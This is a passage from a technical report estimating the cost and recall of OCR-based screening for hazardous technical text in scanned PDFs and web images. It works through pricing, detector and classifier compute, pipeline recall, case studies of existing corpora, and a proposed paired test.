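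A developer who can spend another $1.5 million could therefore skip the sorting and run OCR on everything, which would also transcribe text in the pictures inside digital pages. That sum is too much for most academic groups but affordable for a large AI company.

### Web images and a cheap text detector

About 1.1 billion of LAION-2B's two billion images contain text. Transcribing them would cost about $210,000 at olmOCR's price, $1.7 million with Textract or Google Vision, and $6.9 million with GPT-4o in batch mode.

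This estimate assumes that an image costs as much to process as a page. With a self-hosted model, an image probably costs less, because most of the processing time goes to generating text and most web images contain only a few words. The estimate also assumes that the developer has already downloaded the images and knows which ones contain text.

To find those images, the developer can first run a text detector, a small network that locates writing without transcribing it. The cost then becomes

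cost per million images = D + s × C

where D is the detector's price per million images, s is the share of images it passes on, and C is the price of OCR. The detector saves money if D is less than (1 − s) × C.

There seems to be no published price for running a text detector at this scale. *POTATR* (2026) describes a small model that finds the structure of tables, which can serve as a rough stand-in. The model generates no text, so its running time doesn't grow with the size of the table. It processes over 52,000 pages an hour on an A10G, at under $50 per million pages. Finding text is simpler, so a text detector would probably cost less.

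| Method for two billion images | OCR at $190 per million | OCR at $1,500 per million |
|---|---|---|
| OCR on every image | $380,000 | $3.0 million |
| Detector, then OCR on the 54.6% with text | $307,000 | $1.7 million |
| Detector, then OCR on the 2% with over 100 words | $108,000 | $160,000 |

If OCR is cheap, first running a detector to check each image for text saves only about a fifth of the cost. The real saving is probably smaller, because an OCR model finishes quickly on an image with no text. The detector would still help prevent hallucinated text.

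Sending only images with a lot of text to OCR saves far more, but it would exclude the bread slide, which has just 33 words. A cut-off of 20 words would include it. The right cut-off depends on how short a hazardous text can be and still be useful. A developer would have to judge that, because prices don't show it. The detector will also miss some text.

### Transcribing costs more than classifying

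Classifying a transcript takes much less time than producing it. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) gives processing times for batches of 200 issues of historical newspapers. OCR with a VLM took 28.6 minutes per batch and a second pass with Tesseract took 16.5 minutes, while text classification took 1 minute. Processing the whole collection would take about 1,650 hours on a machine with eight L40S GPUs and cost an estimated $25,000.

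A rough calculation for a hazard classifier gives a similar ratio. A network needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. ModernBERT-Large, the network in O'Brien and colleagues' filter, has about 400 million parameters, and Blecher and colleagues found an average of about 1,400 tokens on a page of a research paper. A million pages then require

2 × 400 million × 1,400 × 1 million ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

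If an H100 performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a cautious assumption, this takes about 3 GPU-hours and costs $8. RolmOCR needs 54 GPU-hours for the same pages. The $8 covers every page, so a developer can afford to skip the blocklist for OCR transcripts.

Classifying text also takes less GPU time than having a model judge the images. In *What Does the Model See?*, a 12-billion-parameter model took 0.26 seconds of GPU time to classify a news video from its extracted text and 1.11 seconds to classify it from frames and sound. Describing the video first and then classifying the description took 1.42 seconds. These times exclude OCR and speech transcription because the researchers ran those steps once and reused the results for several models.

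### The added cost of screening

O'Brien and colleagues calculated that filtering took 0.83% as much computation as training their model. About 70% of that went into preparing the filter, mostly generating and labelling examples with larger language models. Running the filter over the whole corpus took about 0.25% as much computation as training, and a developer who reused the filter for another model would need to repeat only that step.

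Measured in GPU time, filtering came to 18% of training, well above the 0.83% figure. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The GPUs were probably idle or underused for much of the filtering run, since the word search uses ordinary processors. A developer who rents GPUs by the hour pays for that idle time, so doing the word search on cheaper machines first would save money.

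Both percentages are for text that was already digital. For scans, OCR can take more GPU time than training. Based on O'Brien and colleagues' figures, training their 6.9-billion-parameter model on a million pages of 1,400 tokens each would take about 40 GPU-hours. Transcribing those pages with RolmOCR would take 54. But OCR time doesn't depend on the size of the model being trained. A model ten times as large would need about 400 GPU-hours to train on the same text, and OCR would add only 13%.

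Whether screening should bear the cost of OCR depends on what else the developer needs the transcripts for:

| Use of the scanned pages | New work for screening | Added cost per million pages | Added cost for 4.8 billion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the transcripts | Classifier | $8 | $40,000 |
| Training on page images, with transcripts as targets | Classifier | $8 | $40,000 |
| Training on page images without transcripts | OCR and classifier | $153 | $0.7 million |

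The table uses RolmOCR's speed and the classifier estimate above. In the first two cases, the developer has to pay for OCR anyway, so cost is a poor reason to skip screening. In the third case, OCR makes up about 95% of the added cost.

O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 compute contract for all the pretraining in their project. Screening untranscribed page images on the scale of FinePDFs would have cost them more than training all their models.

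## How much hazardous text the whole process can catch

Whether screening is worth its price depends on how much hazardous text it catches. If a passage exists only as pixels, three things have to go right before a text filter can remove it. The developer has to send the file to OCR, the software has to produce a usable transcript, and the classifier has to flag that transcript. Overall recall is therefore a product:

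recall = share of items sent to OCR × share of those transcribed usably × share of those transcripts flagged

For a rough estimate, assume that a developer sends 80% of such items to OCR. Hugging Face's OCR run finished on 86% of the files it received, and O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test on clean text. Then

0.80 × 0.86 × 0.98 ≈ 0.67

Out of 1,000 hazardous items, 200 never reach OCR, 112 fail there and 14 get past the word search, which leaves 674.

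A perfect hazard classifier would raise the share of hazardous text caught only from 67% to 69%. Perfect OCR would raise it to 78%, and sending every item to OCR would raise it to 84%. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that 80% of the items that need OCR are sent to it. At the 71% recall estimated earlier for Hugging Face's sorting classifier, the share caught would be 60%. At the CCpdf rule's 97%, it would be 82%.

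### Why the true figure may be lower

The 86% completion rate counts a file as a success if OCR produced any output, even garbled text. To estimate the share of usable transcripts, a developer could run an error detector, such as Langlais and colleagues' OCRerrcr, on a sample. OCRerrcr has 400 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled OCR errors. It is slow on a very large corpus, but a sample is enough for this estimate.

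The 98% figure is good evidence about papers, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues took the web pages in their test from those that the blocklist had already matched, so the test could not reveal any hazardous web page that the blocklist had missed. In the two-stage version of the filter, the neural network can also clear documents that the word search caught, which can only lower recall.

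OCR errors further reduce the share of hazardous text that the whole process catches. At a character error rate of 5%, the word search had a 21% chance of catching the bread slide with its two listed terms. Using 0.21 instead of 0.98 for the word search lowers the overall share to 14%. Skipping the word search would avoid much of that loss.

Difficult scans have a less obvious effect. Suppose half of the hazardous items are easy and succeed at every step, while the other half are faded scans with success rates of 60%, 72% and 96%. The averages are still 80%, 86% and 98%, but the overall recall is

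½ × 1 + ½ × (0.60 × 0.72 × 0.96) ≈ 0.71

Overall recall is slightly above 67% because the steps often fail on the same items. For the faded scans, recall is only 41%. If most hazardous text that exists only as pixels is in old manuals, 41% is the more relevant number, and success rates measured on ordinary files will be too optimistic at every step.

### Copies elsewhere

Copies of the same text can raise or lower the amount of hazardous text caught. Suppose a procedure appears in three different scans, and the filter has an independent 67% chance of detecting each one. The chance that it flags at least one is 96%. A developer who then searches for near-copies of everything flagged could remove all three.

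Without that search, copies make hazardous text harder to catch, because there is a 70% chance that at least one of the three gets through. The search can also miss scans that have no transcript, because developers usually find near-copies by comparing text.

### What the misses mean for the model

The effect of the 326 misses depends on which of the two uses the developer makes of the transcripts.

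| Training data | Hazardous items that reach the model, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Transcripts only | About 14 |
| Page images without transcripts | About 326 |

In a text-only corpus, the 312 items without a usable transcript normally drop out and only the 14 that the classifier missed remain, so a developer of a text-only model should concentrate on the classifier. A developer who trains on images should concentrate on sorting and OCR. If a model is trained on page images with transcripts as targets, a scan with no transcript drops out because it has no target, but a typed handbook with a pasted slide may be included, with the typed text as its target and the slide visible on the page.

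The amount of hazardous text that gets through may matter more than the percentage. In the DETER experiments, about 100,000 tokens let a filtered model catch up, which is only about 70 pages at 1,400 tokens per page. The same pages might teach a model less if they were scattered through a huge corpus, but a filter that catches two thirds of a large body of hazardous text could miss far more than 70 pages.

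### Text in social media images

Social media companies faced this problem years ago because people often post images that contain text. Facebook's *Rosetta* (2018) describes a system that extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day on Facebook and Instagram. At that rate, it could process the two billion images in LAION-2B in about two days.

Rosetta works in four steps:

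1. A small classifier estimates whether an image contains text, and only likely images continue.
2. A network draws a box around each word, after the software has resized the image to 800 pixels on its longer side.
3. A second network transcribes each word separately, using the CTC rule described earlier.
4. The system stores the words and their positions, so that hate-speech classifiers, photo search and other programs can use them.

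The technical paper, *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018), gives accuracy only as improvements over a baseline. The final recogniser got 48% more words right than an older design trained on artificial images. Neither account gives an absolute error rate or says how much more harmful content Facebook caught. Rosetta is good evidence that OCR followed by classification can run at this scale, but it gives no figure for recall.

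A result from Borisyuk and colleagues supports approximate matching. The combined system lost 37% fewer words when they ignored capitals and accepted words with one wrong character than when they required exact matches.

Rosetta shrinks images to 800 pixels, which is fine for the large print on a meme but poor for a manual, because ten-point type on a letter-size page ends up only about 10 pixels high. But its recogniser spells words out character by character instead of choosing from a dictionary, so it can transcribe an unusual technical name that was not in its training data.

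*Memes in the Wild* (2021) reports a smaller test of the same idea. A naive Bayes classifier sorted memes into hateful and harmless ones using their OCR text, after the researchers had removed every word that the OCR software rated less than 50% likely to be correct. Copying that step could be risky in hazard screening, because the low-confidence words on a technical page may well be the rare names that a blocklist is meant to match.

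### Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. According to *DataComp* (2023), its makers discarded pairs that an image filter or a text filter flagged as not safe for work, and their download script blurs detected faces. None of these steps transcribes the words in the images.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, used OCR to look for personal information that was still there. They downloaded a random thousandth of the collection, 12.8 million pairs, although 21% of the image links no longer worked. To choose an OCR program, they transcribed 100 of the images by hand and compared four candidates:

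| Program | Share of the true words found | Share of output words that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | 68% | 57% |
| EasyOCR | 47% | 44% |
| Tesseract | 18% | 18% |
| TrOCR | 8% | 5% |

These scores are far below those on document benchmarks, probably because many of the images were screenshots or product photographs of uneven quality. If a blocklist requires two particular words and PaddleOCR has a 68% chance of finding each, it finds both less than half the time.

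The researchers ran PaddleOCR on the whole sample, searched the transcripts for keywords and personal data, and checked the matches by eye. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" matched 3,770 images, of which they could download 3,634. Only 805 of these (22%) showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not clearly fake. For 168 of the 805, they confirmed that the person had a public online profile. From these 168, they estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. Scaling up the 805 in the same way gives about 800,000 images of résumés and cover letters.

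OCR and a simple word search can find documents that image and caption filters miss, and the same should hold for many technical pages. The audit doesn't show what share of the résumés it found. It probably missed many, because searching the captions for similar words produced about 14,000 more matches that the team could not check in full. A hazard screener should search captions as well as transcripts.

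Résumés are also fairly easy to find, since many have a recognizable title in large print, while a page of instructions may have no heading. On the full collection, the same résumé search would return over 3.6 million images, too many to check by eye, so a classifier would have to do most of the checking.

Hong and colleagues also counted matches from an automatic tool that detects personal data. It reported 3.3 million names in the transcripts and 1.3 million in the captions, but only 3,000 e-mail addresses in the transcripts and 16,000 in the captions. Many of these matches were false, and captions may contain more addresses. OCR errors may also explain part of the gap, because the tool detects an e-mail address only if nearly every character is right. Product codes and chemical formulas would be vulnerable to the same errors.

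### Toxicity filtering of LLaVA's data

Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, cleaned 558,000 image-caption pairs used to pretrain LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They screened the images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether images are safe, and did not use OCR. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images under a policy that covers weapons and criminal planning as well as hate and nudity. A language model then reviewed LlavaGuard's written explanations and confirmed 7,111 of the flagged images. A separate text classifier flagged 892 captions.

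Kanjula and colleagues removed 7,531 pairs in all, about 1.3% of the collection. These totals imply that only 472 pairs were flagged by both filters, so the caption classifier flagged less than 7% of the pictures that the image filter found. That fits the earlier evidence that captions are a poor guide to what an image contains. But they did not check how many of the removals were correct, and mistakes by either filter may explain some of the disagreement.

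A hazard screener can learn little from the study about text in images. The bread slide looks harmless and is captioned "slide 12". LlavaGuard might have been able to read the five steps, as many VLMs can, but the study did not test this.

### What developers disclose

Published accounts of image and PDF corpora often list several kinds of filter, which are easy to confuse. Spam filters remove advertisements, quality filters remove text that is unlikely to help training, personal-data filters remove information about individuals, and toxicity filters remove hateful or sexual material. None of these is designed to detect dangerous technical knowledge.

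| Corpus | Spam or quality filter | Personal-data measures | Toxicity filter | Technical-hazard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's PDFs | Yes | Yes | None described | None described |
| FinePDFs | Yes | Yes, for e-mail and IP addresses | None described | None described |
| CommonPool | None described | Face blurring | Yes | None described |

"None described" means only that. The developers may have run checks they did not publish, and the corpora may contain little hazardous text.

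*Olmo 3* describes how the model's developers filtered 160 million PDFs after OCR. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million. A language model with 12 billion parameters then checked the first page of each document for sensitive personal information, and a smaller one used the first 5,000 characters to determine the type of document, so the developers could remove a bank statement but keep a conference paper that names its authors. These checks removed 4.9% of the documents. Further rules removed leftover files in other languages and any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which left 108 million. Text from these PDFs made up 13.6% of the tokens in the main training mix, so whatever the filters missed could matter.

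The rule about numbers may accidentally remove some technical data sheets, but it would keep a procedure written in ordinary sentences. The personal-data step is more relevant to hazard screening because it shows that a developer can run well over a hundred million documents through a fairly large language model.

Quality filters can work against a hazard filter. Hugging Face tested a classifier that rated PDFs from 0 to 5 for their value as instruction material, and its scoring guide gave 4 points to how-to guides and instruction manuals. The company used the scores only to remove spam, which scored below 1, from the English files. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring documents would probably raise the share of step-by-step procedures in the corpus, both harmless and hazardous.

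Some developers disclose filters for harmful content, but not ones that screen OCR text for hazardous content. OpenAI used a CBRN filter for the gpt-oss models, which were trained only on text. Arnett and colleagues built the Celadon classifier for a corpus with a lot of OCR text, but it rates violence and bias.

Checking by hand can reveal a quality filter's mistakes. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model trained partly on scanned books. Its developers built a score to detect garbled text, then read 20 flagged and 20 unflagged documents. Twelve of the flagged documents were garbled. In three of ten unflagged OCR documents, the software had mixed together lines from two-column pages. The score also flagged 29% of a collection of readable classical texts because their old vocabulary was missing from a word list based on the modern web. The developers decided not to use the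 score on those texts.

A sample of 40 was enough for garbled pages because they are common, but missed hazardous pages are too rare to find this way. If one item in 10,000 is hazardous and the filter misses a third of them, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 unflagged items to find a single miss. A developer therefore needs test items with known labels to measure recall.

### A direct test

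The three-step estimate borrows its numbers from different projects. A developer could replace it with a direct measurement by turning labelled text into pictures and running the whole process on them:

1. Take labelled documents that the classifier did not train on, and run the classifier on their original text.
2. Render the same documents as page images, slides and screenshots with no text layer.
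3. Add ordinary scan damage, such as a slight tilt, blur, faint print and image compression. Print and scan some of them for comparison.
4. Mix the results with normal files and run the usual sorting, OCR and classification.
5. Compare the two verdicts for each document, and record the step at which each lost document dropped out.

O'Brien and colleagues already have 30,330 labelled documents held back for testing, 10,809 of them hazardous by their definition. A team that wants to publish its test files could use a harmless subject such as medicine or baking.

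The comparison is paired, meaning that each document serves as its own control. If the classifier flags the text but not the picture, the subject and wording can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both. Suppose a test with 1,000 hazardous documents gives these invented results:

| | Flagged after OCR | Not flagged after OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as original text | 640 | 310 |
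| Not flagged as original text | 10 | 40 |

Recall falls from 95% on the original text to 65% on the pictures. The share of correct verdicts that survive is

retention = flagged both times / flagged as original text = 640/950 ≈ 67%

With 1,000 documents, the 30-point fall in recall has a margin of error of about three points. The ten documents that the classifier flagged only after OCR are probably borderline cases that noise pushed over the threshold. Running the same test on harmless documents would show how many false alarms OCR adds.

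The developer should also record the kind of damage in each transcript. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) sorts old texts by whether they have low, medium or high levels of inserted, deleted and substituted characters. Sorting the transcripts the same way would show whether missing passages cause more wrong verdicts than misspellings do, and so whether to spend money on better OCR or a classifier that tolerates noise.

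Two studies described earlier come close to this test. Jiang and colleagues inserted OCR errors into clean sentences, so their test could not include missing pages or misplaced columns. The study of Chinese schoolchildren's essays did test OCR followed by classification, but on single handwritten sentences and without a sorting step. Neither result can replace a measurement on printed technical pages.

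Rendered pages come from clean text in modern fonts, and their simulated damage is more regular than real stains, folds and decades-old photocopying. A developer should therefore add a few hundred real scans, transcribe them by hand and run the classifier on both the transcripts and the OCR output. Recall will probably be lower on the real scans than on the rendered pages, and it better indicates how the process would perform on old manuals.
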